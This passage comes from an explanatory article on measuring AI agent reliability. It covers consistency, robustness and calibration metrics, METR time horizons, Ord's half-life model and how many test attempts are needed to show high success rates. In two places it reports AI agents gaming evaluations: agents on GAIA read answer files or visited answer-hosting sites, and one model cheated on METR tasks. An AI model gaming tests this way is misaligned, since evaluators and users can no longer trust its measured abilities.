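Each of the three robustness metrics is the success rate under changed conditions divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1. For the rewording test, GPT-4o rewrote each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. For the format test, the researchers renamed data fields and changed how values were written, for example from "14:00" to "2:00 PM". For the fault test, they made 20% of tool calls go wrong, mostly with timeouts, server errors and rate limits.

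To measure predictability, the researchers asked the agent after each task to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Calibration is 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and the actual success rate among tasks with similar confidence. Discrimination is the share of all success-failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The Brier score is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and result, with success as 1 and failure as 0.

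To measure safety, a model judge checked the record of each task for broken rules, such as refunding the wrong amount or skipping an identity check. Compliance is the share of tasks with no violation. Harm severity covers only tasks with a violation. Each task's worst violation gets a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and the score is 1 minus the average weight.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out so that a good average cannot hide a rare disaster. The outcome metric, which measures whether the agent gets the same result each time, makes up a third of the consistency score and therefore only a ninth of the overall score.

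### How much reliability has risen

Rabanser and colleagues found that over 24 months of model releases, accuracy (their name for the success rate) climbed steadily while reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. According to *What makes AI Agents Reliable?*, an account of the February preprint by the software company causaLens, the trend on GAIA was 0.21 a year for accuracy and 0.03 for reliability. These figures come from 14 models and predate corrections to the study, so they are a rough guide to its original claim.

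Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives current figures for the two benchmarks combined. Accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% across the 15 agents, and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. The most accurate agent has a reliability of 0.85.

| Metric | Range over 15 agents | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Same outcome | 0.55–0.87 | 0.85 |
| Same mix of actions | 0.77–0.90 | 0.79 |
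| Same order of actions | 0.58–0.78 | 0.63 |
| Same resources | 0.68–0.81 | 0.74 |
| Tool faults | 0.81–1.00 | 1.00 |
| Changed formats | 0.82–1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reworded instructions | 0.76–0.96 | 0.90 |
| Calibration | 0.36–0.93 | 0.80 |
| Discrimination | 0.54–0.75 | 0.54 |
| Brier score | 0.43–0.84 | 0.81 |
| Compliance | 0.67–0.99 | 0.99 |
| Harm severity | 0.39–0.88 | 0.88 |

Every agent was more consistent in which actions it chose than in the order it took them. This matters to someone auditing the work, even when the results agree. The most accurate agent's discrimination score is more worrying. The agent succeeded four times in five, but its confidence was almost useless for identifying the failures.

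The final version of the study corrected a mistake in the outcome metric. The original formula overstated the variation by a factor of 1.25 for five attempts, so every task with mixed results got a negative score, which the software set to zero. In effect, the old metric was the share of tasks on which all five attempts agreed. That is why Rabanser and colleagues reported outcome consistency of only 30% to 75% in February.

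The researchers also found that agents could cheat on GAIA. The correct answer was in a file that the agent could open, file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and many agents went straight to websites that host the answers. Other faults lowered agents' scores, including a missing software component that made them fail every task with an Excel file. Princeton's team has fixed all these faults, so scores from before and after the fixes are not directly comparable.

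### Reliability or ability?

Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent capable enough never to fail is automatically reliable, but current agents, they note, are far from that point. They argue that two agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in reliability if one fails on a fixed set of tasks and the other can fail on any task. This is right in principle, and their own data show how far the metrics separate reliability from accuracy in practice.

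Anyone who knows an agent's accuracy on both benchmarks can already make a good guess at its overall reliability score. Across the 15 agents in the tracker, the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is 0.92, where 1 would mean that all the points fall on a straight line. For GAIA alone, using the scores on Princeton's *Benchmark* page, the correlation is 0.76. Agents with similar accuracy can still differ in reliability. One with 50.3% accuracy has a reliability of 0.80, while another with 52.8% has 0.73.

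The two scales are also hard to compare. From the least to the most accurate agent, accuracy rises by 63 percentage points and reliability by only 0.16. But the least accurate agent, which fails five tasks in six, already has a reliability of 0.69, so reliability could rise by at most 0.31. The failure rate falls from 83% to 20%, about a quarter of its former level, while the gap between reliability and a perfect score of 1 falls from 0.31 to 0.15, about half. Reliability still lags, but by much less than it appears to when both are plotted on the same graph.

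The outcome metric has a different weakness, which is that an agent can score well by failing consistently. On GAIA, the least accurate agent (12.9%) and the most accurate (79.2%) both score 0.84, because the results of an agent that nearly always fails can't vary much. We can allow for this by calculating the share of each agent's variance that lies within tasks, which was 37% for GPT-6 Astra on ShellBench. On GAIA, it is about 44% for the least accurate agent and 30% for the most accurate, so the most accurate agent is steadier.

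This casts some doubt on the study's finding that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. Part of that pattern could come from small models failing the same tasks every time. But that can't explain all of it, because some weak agents also choose a steadier mix of actions. One with 44.2% accuracy scores 0.88 on that metric, against 0.79 for the most accurate agent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they know more ways to solve a task. A user may not mind that variation if those ways all work.

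The Brier score also depends directly on accuracy. If an agent is right a fraction a of the time and always states a as its confidence, it scores 1 − a(1 − a). The most accurate agent on GAIA would have scored 0.84 this way, by stating a confidence of 79% on every task, but it actually scored 0.80. That score reflects how often the agent succeeds, not any knowledge of which answers are wrong, even though it compares well with the others in the table.

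The individual metrics are therefore more useful than the overall score. Discrimination, the order of actions and sensitivity to rewording are only loosely related to accuracy, and each can show a fault that a developer could work on.

### Rewording and tool faults

Most agents score close to 1 when tools fail, but the test exposes them to few failures. In the pseudocode that Rabanser and colleagues published, the test software itself retries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. Only 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of faults survive the retries, so the agent sees an error on about 2% of its calls. The high scores show that agents can cope with an occasional error, but they are little evidence of how agents would handle a long outage, such as a booking system that stays down all afternoon.

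Rewording hurt performance more, especially on GAIA, where the scores run from 0.66 to 1.00. The most accurate agent there scored 0.88, so its success rate fell from 79% to about 70% when the same questions were carelessly worded, and it failed nearly one and a half times as often. Most leading models lost little on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because an airline request leads to a narrow set of valid actions however the customer phrases it, while a slightly different reading of a GAIA question can lead to a completely different web search.

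In *Consistency as a Testable Property*, Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) tested agents on software repair, data transformation and function calling. They found that agents that withstood rewording were brittle when the structure of the task changed. The Princeton agents showed the opposite pattern, probably because the two teams changed different things. The Princeton team's format test involved renaming fields and rewriting dates. Raj and colleagues moved the bug report into a simulated issue tracker that the agent had to query, renamed variables throughout a project, and added decoy functions to the documentation. Rabanser and colleagues, the Princeton team, acknowledge that their format changes cover only a small part of what agents meet in real use.

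Raj and colleagues also improved on the method by running the original task several times. An agent's actions differ between runs of the same task, so a difference after rewording may not be caused by the rewording. They therefore test whether the altered runs differ from the original runs more than the original runs differ from one another. One of their measures gives extra weight to differences late in a run. Early differences may be harmless exploration, while late ones suggest that the agent is still unsure what to do as it finishes.

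### Do newer models change the result?

The final version of the Princeton study added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, all noticeably more accurate than earlier models. It again found small reliability gains on τ-bench, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The study has not yet covered GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable.

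ShellBench allows a rough check on one of these. GPT-6 Astra's three-attempt results give a consistency of 0.72 under Princeton's outcome formula, after adjusting from three attempts to five. The two agents in Princeton's study closest to it in accuracy, at 62.2% and 66.5%, both score 0.69. The comparison is weak evidence because the tasks are different and errors by the ShellBench judge may have lowered GPT-6 Astra's score. It suggests that GPT-6 Astra is about as consistent as older agents were at the same success rate, and that newer models repeat their results more often mainly because they succeed more often.

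## How success falls as tasks get longer

An agent can do almost every step of a task correctly and still usually fail, because one mistake can spoil the whole result. In the simplest model, a task has n steps, each step succeeds with chance p whatever happened before it, and the task succeeds only if every step does. The chance of success is then p^n. If the shop owner's agent matches each receipt correctly 99% of the time, it gets all 40 right in 0.99^40 = 67% of months. At the same accuracy per step, a 100-step task succeeds 37% of the time.

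| Errors per step | Success over 100 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 1% | 37% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 693 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 6,931 |

Once errors are rare, small gains in accuracy allow much longer tasks. For example, an agent that goes from 99% to 99.9% accuracy per step can take on tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

The model treats errors on different steps as independent, though they often have a common cause. Suppose an agent misreads the bank's date format in 1% of months and gets every receipt in those months wrong, but otherwise makes no mistakes. Its accuracy per receipt is 99%, and it also gets 99% of months entirely right, however many receipts each month has. Success on a long task therefore depends on how errors cluster as well as how common they are.

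### Repairing mistakes

The formula p^n also assumes that every error is final. A real agent can reread a receipt, run a test that fails, or notice that the totals don't balance. Suppose it makes an error on a share e of its steps, then notices and repairs a share r of those errors. The chance of success over n steps becomes

(1 − e(1 − r))^n

If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps (e = 1%) and repairs 90% of those errors (r = 90%), only one step in 1,000 leaves an unrepaired error, and success over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Making a tenth as many errors and repairing none would have the same effect. If each repair takes five extra steps, a 100-step task grows by only about 4.5 steps on average.

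An agent can correct a wrong spreadsheet entry, but it can't undo some errors, such as sending an email by mistake. It also has to notice an error before fixing it, and an agent that has confidently matched the hotel bill to the wrong payment has no particular reason to check the match again.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued in talks in 2023 that errors compound as language models write longer answers. These models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and LeCun assumed that each token has some probability e of making the answer wrong. If later tokens can never correct the error, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. He concluded that fixing this would require a major redesign.

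The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that an answer can never recover from a mistake. A model that writes a wrong subtotal can recalculate it a few lines later, and an agent also gets feedback from outside, such as error messages from programs it runs. Suppose an agent writes a million tokens during a task and succeeds half the time. If LeCun's model were exact, fewer than one token in a million could be a mistake. Agents mistype commands and misremember file names far more often than that, so they must be recovering from most of their mistakes.

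A weaker version of the argument still holds. If an agent leaves some errors unrepaired at a steady rate, its chance of success must fall exponentially as tasks get longer, though perhaps very slowly. Researchers can test whether the rate of unrepaired errors is steady.

### What makes later steps worse

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a long but simple task. Each model received a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers. On every turn, it was given one or more of the words and had to add their numbers to a running total. The dictionary and instructions supplied all the knowledge and planning the task required, so any failure was one of execution. A turn counted as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong.

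Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. This could have been because the conversation was getting longer or because it contained the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier turns so that a chosen share of the totals was wrong, then compared accuracy at the same later turn. The more errors the history contained, the more new errors the model made, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models could keep going for more turns, but they were no less prone to self-conditioning. A plausible reason for the effect is that pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in the same manner, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum.

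If the first error makes the task fail, self-conditioning doesn't affect whether the task succeeds. But it harms agents that rely on repairing their mistakes, because they make errors more often just when they most need to be careful.

Self-conditioning largely disappeared in models that reasoned before each answer. Reasoning also let models complete many more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 completed more than 1,000, and the next best, Claude Sonnet 4, completed 432. These models date from 2025, and leading agents now normally reason as they work, so self-conditioning is probably a smaller problem than it was. Developers still have reason to clear failed attempts from an agent's context. They can also split a task into very small steps and have several runs vote on each one.

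Hägele, Gema and colleagues studied a different effect of length in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026). They ran models repeatedly on the same questions and split the average error into two parts. Bias is the part that recurs in every run, and variance is the part that changes from run to run. Their measure of incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

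An agent that always converts euros at last year's rate has an incoherence of 0, while one that picks a different wrong rate each time, with no tendency to go too high or too low, has an incoherence of 1.

The longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their failures became. This held in every test, including science questions, software repair and questions about a model's own goals. Hard questions take longer, which could explain part of this, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question. Runs in which a model happened to reason for longer than usual were much more incoherent. But giving models a larger reasoning budget made them slightly more coherent. A long run may therefore be a sign that the model's reasoning has gone wrong, rather than the cause.

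Incoherence is a ratio, so it can be high even if the agent doesn't fail often. It rises when training removes the recurring errors and leaves the random ones. High incoherence suggests that repeated attempts could help on long tasks, and averaging several answers reduced incoherence in the study.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Steps are an awkward unit for comparing real tasks, since one agent may use a single command where another uses 20. METR instead measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%.

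METR first times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent and work as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, METR records two hours. For tasks without reliable times, METR uses expert estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

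The agent then attempts every task six times (a March 2026 account of the method gives eight as typical), and each attempt passes or fails. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results, using the logarithm of task length. For a task of length t, the predicted success rate is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The fitting program picks the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any success rate p:

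t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 80%, the term in brackets is one quarter. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, so its β is about 0.6. With that slope, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by 1.5.

The 12 hours in a 12-hour horizon is how long the task takes a person. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since many people could share the work. The horizon therefore doesn't measure how much work someone can hand over in one batch. By the same rule, the shop owner's 40 receipts are closer to 40 short tasks than to one long one. The owner still needs all 40 matches to be right, so p^n is a better guide to that job than the agent's time horizon.

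The people METR times are also new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

### The latest values

METR's original set of tasks, from March 2025, was too easy for later models. In January 2026, METR enlarged it from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take a person eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. The change raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%. Because the older models' horizons fell and the newer ones' rose, the estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131.

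In March, METR removed a penalty on steep slopes that had been included in the fitting program by mistake. The penalty had made every curve a little too flat, and removing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 14.5 hours to just under 12, while its 80% horizon rose from 63 minutes to about 70. The 70-minute figure follows from METR's statement that a further adjustment would raise the 80% horizon by 9%, to 76 minutes.

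| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 h | 32 min–1 h 46 min |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min–8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min–12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 5.3–66 h |

The first four rows are January estimates, made before the correction. The interval in the last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, forecast in January that the best 50% horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, and by March thought this forecast was much too low. But Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally, because the benchmark had few very long tasks left that could distinguish between strong models.

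METR has warned since 8 May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks take a person that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. A 40-hour horizon would be longer than any task in the set, so the curve would have no results at that length to constrain it.

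In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. The model still sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. In the same month, METR could not settle on a time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks. Metavert reports that the estimate was 11.3 hours if attempts that involved cheating counted as failures, 71 hours if METR excluded them, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of these estimates robust.

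METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and uses a set of tasks that includes much longer ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This agrees with the earlier measurements. Two doublings at this pace would take Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours in February to 48 hours in September. However, the models still fell short of people on work that called for judgement instead of a checkable answer.

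### How firm the estimates are

The trend in time horizons is much more certain than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons while allowing for errors in METR's human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were consistently off by as much as one person typically differs from another. An error that multiplies every human time by the same factor multiplies every horizon by that factor too, so the doubling time doesn't change. The analysis could not rule out that METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which would affect the trend.

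It is unclear whether the published horizons are too high or too low. METR records only successful human attempts, and ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed ones would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. METR's March analysis, however, suggests that horizons may be too high. About 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of the task's true length, and METR's own estimates are within a factor of four, so the tasks that appear longest probably include many whose length METR has overestimated. Correcting for that could lower Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR stresses that this is very uncertain.

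A handful of tasks can also change a model's measured horizon. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most models' horizons changed by only 5% to 10%. Claude Opus 4.6's drop came almost entirely from a few machine-learning tasks on which it did especially well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR thinks the scores are genuine. If so, the drop reflects how few long tasks there are.

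Human time is an imperfect measure of how difficult a task is for an agent. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Within that range, a small gain in ability can multiply a model's time horizon, so progress from three minutes to 30 was much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling time therefore doesn't prove that ability is growing steadily.

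A larger dispute is whether these horizons hold for work outside the benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google have released about their own staff's use of agents. For the same models, the extrapolated 80% horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models on 1 September, the extrapolated horizon was 26.7 hours, which was 133 and 177 times the internal figures. The internal horizons were therefore only about 12 and nine minutes.

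Naam gives these numbers partly to criticize the extrapolation, which relies on a different index of AI ability. An 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would be 23 times that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was released less than seven months earlier. If the 80% horizon had instead doubled every 3.6 months, it would have been a little over four hours, still more than 20 times OpenAI's figure. The remaining gap is most likely due to the kind of work. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic grading. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, so a time horizon measured on one kind of work can't be applied to another.

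### Ord's half-life

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simpler account in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Ord supposed that an agent has the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of a task, measured in human time. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance:

p = 2^(−t/h)

If an agent has the same probability p of getting through each minute of a task, its success rate on an n-minute task is p^n. An agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks would then succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. The horizon at any other success rate q is the 50% horizon h multiplied by ln q / ln ½.

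| Success rate | Horizon as a fraction of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.15 |
| 99% | 0.0145 |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 |

Past a 90% success rate, each extra nine shortens the tasks an agent can handle by a factor of about ten. If time horizons keep doubling at a constant rate, raising the success rate at a given task length from 50% to 99% takes about six doublings, or 22 months at 3.6 months each.

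Ord's model fitted the early data quite well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes in METR's original results, from which Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, close to METR's figure of 15. But for Claude Opus 4.6 it predicts an 80% horizon of 3 hours 51 minutes, more than three times METR's figure of 70 minutes. Opus 4.6's success rate falls faster on short tasks and more slowly on long ones than it would if fatal errors occurred at a constant rate.

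One explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of two hours on half of all tasks and 50 hours on the rest. Its overall success rate falls to 80% at 1.4 hours and to 50% at 6.9 hours. The 80% horizon is then a fifth of the 50% horizon, not a third, even though every task follows Ord's law exactly. The difficult tasks cause most of the early failures, and the easy ones keep the average success rate up on longer tasks. METR found that GPT-5 always solved some tasks of a given length and never solved others, which suggests that real tasks of the same length also vary in difficulty.

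Ord noted that people are a further exception, because their success on METR's tasks fell more slowly with length than a constant error rate would predict. He suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, which would make the rate of uncorrected errors fall as the work goes on.

### Why nobody knows the 99% horizon

A user who wants to leave an agent unsupervised cares more about its 99% horizon than its 50% horizon, but Ord's fraction and the logistic formula give very different estimates of the 99% horizon. Using METR's first figures for Claude Opus 4.6 (14.5 hours at 50% and 63 minutes at 80%), it is about 13 minutes by Ord's fraction and about nine seconds by the logistic formula.

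With the corrected figures, the two answers are ten minutes and 19 seconds. METR also tried other curves in its March analysis, including a Weibull curve, which generalises Ord's model by letting the rate of fatal errors rise or fall with length. It also tried another version of the logistic that gave all models the same slope. The table extends each of these curves to 99%, after removing METR's adjustment for errors in task length.

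| Curve for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life, matched to METR's 50% horizon | 11 h 59 min | 3 h 51 min | 10 min |
| Half-life, matched to METR's 80% horizon | 3 h 37 min | 1 h 10 min | 3 min |
| METR's logistic | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min | 19 s |
| Logistic, same slope for all models | 8 h 21 min | 1 h 36 min | 2 min |
| Weibull | 11 h 10 min | 1 h 8 min | 8 s |

The estimates at 99% success differ by a factor of about 80. When METR tested how well its curves predicted results on tasks left out of the fit, the logistic with a single slope did best, which slightly favours the two-minute estimate. METR's usual logistic and the Weibull curve did nearly as well.

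The very short estimates come from a few failures on very easy tasks. A steep logistic curve puts the chance of failing a one-minute task near zero, so when an agent does fail one, the fitting program flattens the whole curve to accommodate it. METR demonstrated this by refitting the curve as if Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. The 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better. The same change would raise the 99% horizon from 19 seconds to roughly four minutes.

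An agent may have no 99% horizon. If it fails one trivial task in 50, through a slip or a misread instruction, its success rate stays below 99% at every task length. One of METR's alternative curves includes such failures by capping success at 99.5%, a figure loosely based on research in which people fail between one in 200 and one in 100 trivial tasks. Shortening tasks can't raise success above the ceiling, so to do that the developer has to find out why the agent fails at things it knows how to do.

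METR does not publish a 99% horizon. It says an accurate one would need many more very short tasks, and that it is harder to design such tasks and measure how long people take on them. The result would also depend heavily on the choice of curve and on any broken tasks. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at about the same pace as those at 50% and 80%. If so, the 99% horizon also doubles every few months, but it could be starting from seconds or minutes.

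### Repeating a long task

In Ord's model, an agent is as likely to succeed at a task k times in a row as to succeed once at a task k times as long. For a task of length t and an agent with half-life h, this probability, pass^k, is 2^(−kt/h). An agent with a 12-hour half-life would therefore have a 50% chance of completing a 90-minute task eight times in a row. If the agent's failures keep recurring on the same tasks, however, pass^k falls much less with each repetition.

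*Beyond pass@1*, a paper from March 2026, measured how success changes with task length by running ten models repeatedly on 396 tasks in four bands of duration. The effect depended strongly on the kind of work. The average score on software engineering fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while the score on document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. The models' ranking also changed with length, so single attempts at short tasks were a poor guide to which model would complete a long task reliably.

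Those scores give credit for the parts of a task the agent completes, which partly hides how errors compound. An agent that reads 99% of invoices correctly gets the same partial credit on 10 invoices as on 100, but its chance of reading every one correctly drops from 90% to 37%. The flat score for document processing is reassuring for someone who will check the work and fix occasional errors, but not for an owner who files the accounts without checking and needs the whole batch to be right.

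## How high a success rate a job needs, and how much testing shows it

Whether the shop owner can leave an agent unsupervised depends on what a mistake costs as well as how often the agent makes one. Suppose a correct result is worth V to the owner, a failure that nobody notices costs L, and the agent costs almost nothing to run. If its success rate is p, an attempt that nobody reviews is worth, on average,

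pV − (1 − p)L

Handing over the task pays when this is above zero, which means

p > L / (V + L)

If a failure costs nine times what a success is worth, the agent has to succeed more than 90% of the time to produce a net gain. If it costs 99 times as much, the break-even rate is 99%. The number of nines in the break-even rate is log₁₀(1 + L/V), where L is the cost of a failure and V is the value of a success, so each tenfold rise in the cost of failure adds about one nine.

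By the same formula, an agent with success rate p breaks even when a failure costs p/(1 − p) times what a success is worth. For GPT-6 Astra, which succeeded 62.5% of the time on ShellBench's everyday tasks, the break-even cost is 1.7 times the value of a success. For Luan's example of an accounting agent that fails one time in seven, it is six times, and losing a third of the accounts surely costs more than that. The 99.9% to 99.999% success rates that Rabanser and colleagues want for high-stakes work would suit tasks where a failure costs roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times what a success is worth.

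L is an average over all failures, so a rare disaster can account for most of it. If 99 of every 100 failures do no harm and the other does 5,000 times as much harm as a success does good, L is 50V and the break-even rate is 98%. An owner who has seen only a few dozen failures has probably not seen a harmful one, and so will set the required success rate too low.

### When reviewing the work pays

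Suppose the owner reviews every result at a cost of R, and the review catches a share d of the failures. Assume that a caught failure does no harm but is worth nothing, and that the review never rejects good work. An attempt is then worth

pV − (1 − p)(1 − d)L − R

Review saves money when the failures it catches would have cost more than the review, or (1 − p)dL > R, where p is the success rate, d is the share of failures that review catches, L is the cost of an unnoticed failure and R is the cost of a review. The table gives the average value of an attempt when a success is worth $100, an unnoticed failure costs $2,000 and a review costs $5.

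| | No review | Review catches 90% | Review catches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with 60% success | −$740 | −$25 | $15 |
| Agent with 95% success | −$5 | $80 | $85 |

A 60% agent whose work the owner reviews can therefore be worth more than a 95% agent whose work nobody checks. But the 60% agent fails eight times as often, so the review has to catch more than seven failures in eight just to let through fewer errors. It also has to make up for 35 fewer successes in every 100 tasks. The weaker agent comes out ahead when

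L × (0.05 − 0.4(1 − d)) > 0.35V + R

If a $5 review catches 95% of failures, this holds when a failure costs more than $1,333. If the review catches only 85%, this doesn't hold however much a failure costs.

The same review would help the 95% agent even more, so a weaker agent is the better choice only when its work is much easier to check. The owner can check the work in minutes if the agent places each receipt beside its payment. With only a list of unmatched payments, the owner may have to repeat the whole search, in which case the agent has saved no work.

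Review becomes less valuable as agents improve. In this example, a $5 review that catches 95% of failures costs more than it saves once the agent's success rate passes about 99.7%.

### Comparing the agent with a person

The break-even formula compares using the agent with leaving the job undone. An owner who would otherwise pay a bookkeeper should use a different comparison. If the bookkeeper makes an unnoticed mistake in a share h of jobs and charges C, while the agent costs c, the agent is the better choice when

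p > (1 − h) − (C − c) / (V + L)

Suppose the bookkeeper gets 98% of months right and costs $63 a month more than the agent. If a correct month is still worth $100 and a failure still costs $2,000, the agent is the better choice when its success rate is above 95%. If a failure costs $200,000, the $63 saving hardly matters, and the agent needs a success rate of almost 98%.

Human error rates can be high. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written code that their projects had already merged, and people may fail up to one trivial task in 100. An owner who demands a 99.9% success rate from an agent may be asking for more than any employee achieves, though that is reasonable if a failure would do enough harm.

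### How many clean attempts a target takes

Once the owner has a target, someone has to show that the agent meets it. If the agent's true failure rate is f, the chance of n independent attempts with no failures is (1 − f)^n. The 95% upper bound on f is the value that makes this chance 5%:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is about 2.996, and statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. By this rule, a hundred attempts without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 3%.

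| Target success rate | Clean attempts needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 |

A test can allow for failures, but it then needs more attempts. Showing a 99% success rate takes 299 attempts with no failures, 473 if the tester plans to allow one, and 628 if the tester plans to allow two. A shop owner with one reconciliation a month would need 25 years to collect 299 clean attempts. A hundred shops could collect them in three months, but only if their accounts are similar.

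The test also fails many agents that meet the target. An agent with a true success rate of 99.5% has only a 22% chance of completing 299 attempts without a failure, and one at 99.9% has a 74% chance. To be likely to pass, an agent has to fail only about a tenth as often as the target allows.

### Why repeats are not new tasks

The rule of three requires independent attempts. Suppose an evaluator runs an agent 30 times on each of 100 randomly sampled tasks and all 3,000 attempts succeed. For failures that recur on the same task, the sample size is 100, so the upper bound on the failure rate is 3%. If all 3,000 attempts were independent, the bound would be 0.1%, enough to show a 99.9% success rate. For example, if the agent always fails on 2% of the tasks that users will bring, the sample has a 13% chance of containing none of those tasks (0.98^100), and repeating the sampled tasks will not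 reveal the failures.

Recurring failures are common, and differences between tasks made up about 63% of the variance in GPT-6 Astra's ShellBench results. Survey statisticians have a correction for clustered data of this kind. If ρ is the share of variance between tasks, m attempts on each of k tasks carry as much information about the average success rate as

km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent attempts. With ρ = 0.63, the 3,000 attempts are worth about 156, and unlimited repeats on the same 100 tasks would be worth no more than 159. The value of ρ could be quite different for an agent near 99%, but the remedy is the same, which is to test more tasks. Raj and colleagues designed their consistency tests accordingly, with guarantees that hold as the number of tasks grows while the number of runs per task stays fixed. They assume that all the tasks come from one distribution, so even thousands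 of tasks from one firm may say little about another's.

The tasks and graders also have to be almost flawless. If faulty tests reject every solution to two of the 100 tasks, a perfect agent scores 98%. If a grader wrongly rejects 1% of good results at random, a perfect agent has a 5% chance of passing 299 attempts in a row. This sensitivity to broken tasks is one reason METR doesn't report 99% horizons. A very reliable agent produces few rejected results, so evaluators can read them all by hand. But if they correct wrong rejections without also looking for wrong acceptances, the corrected success rate will be too high.

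### What driverless cars had to prove

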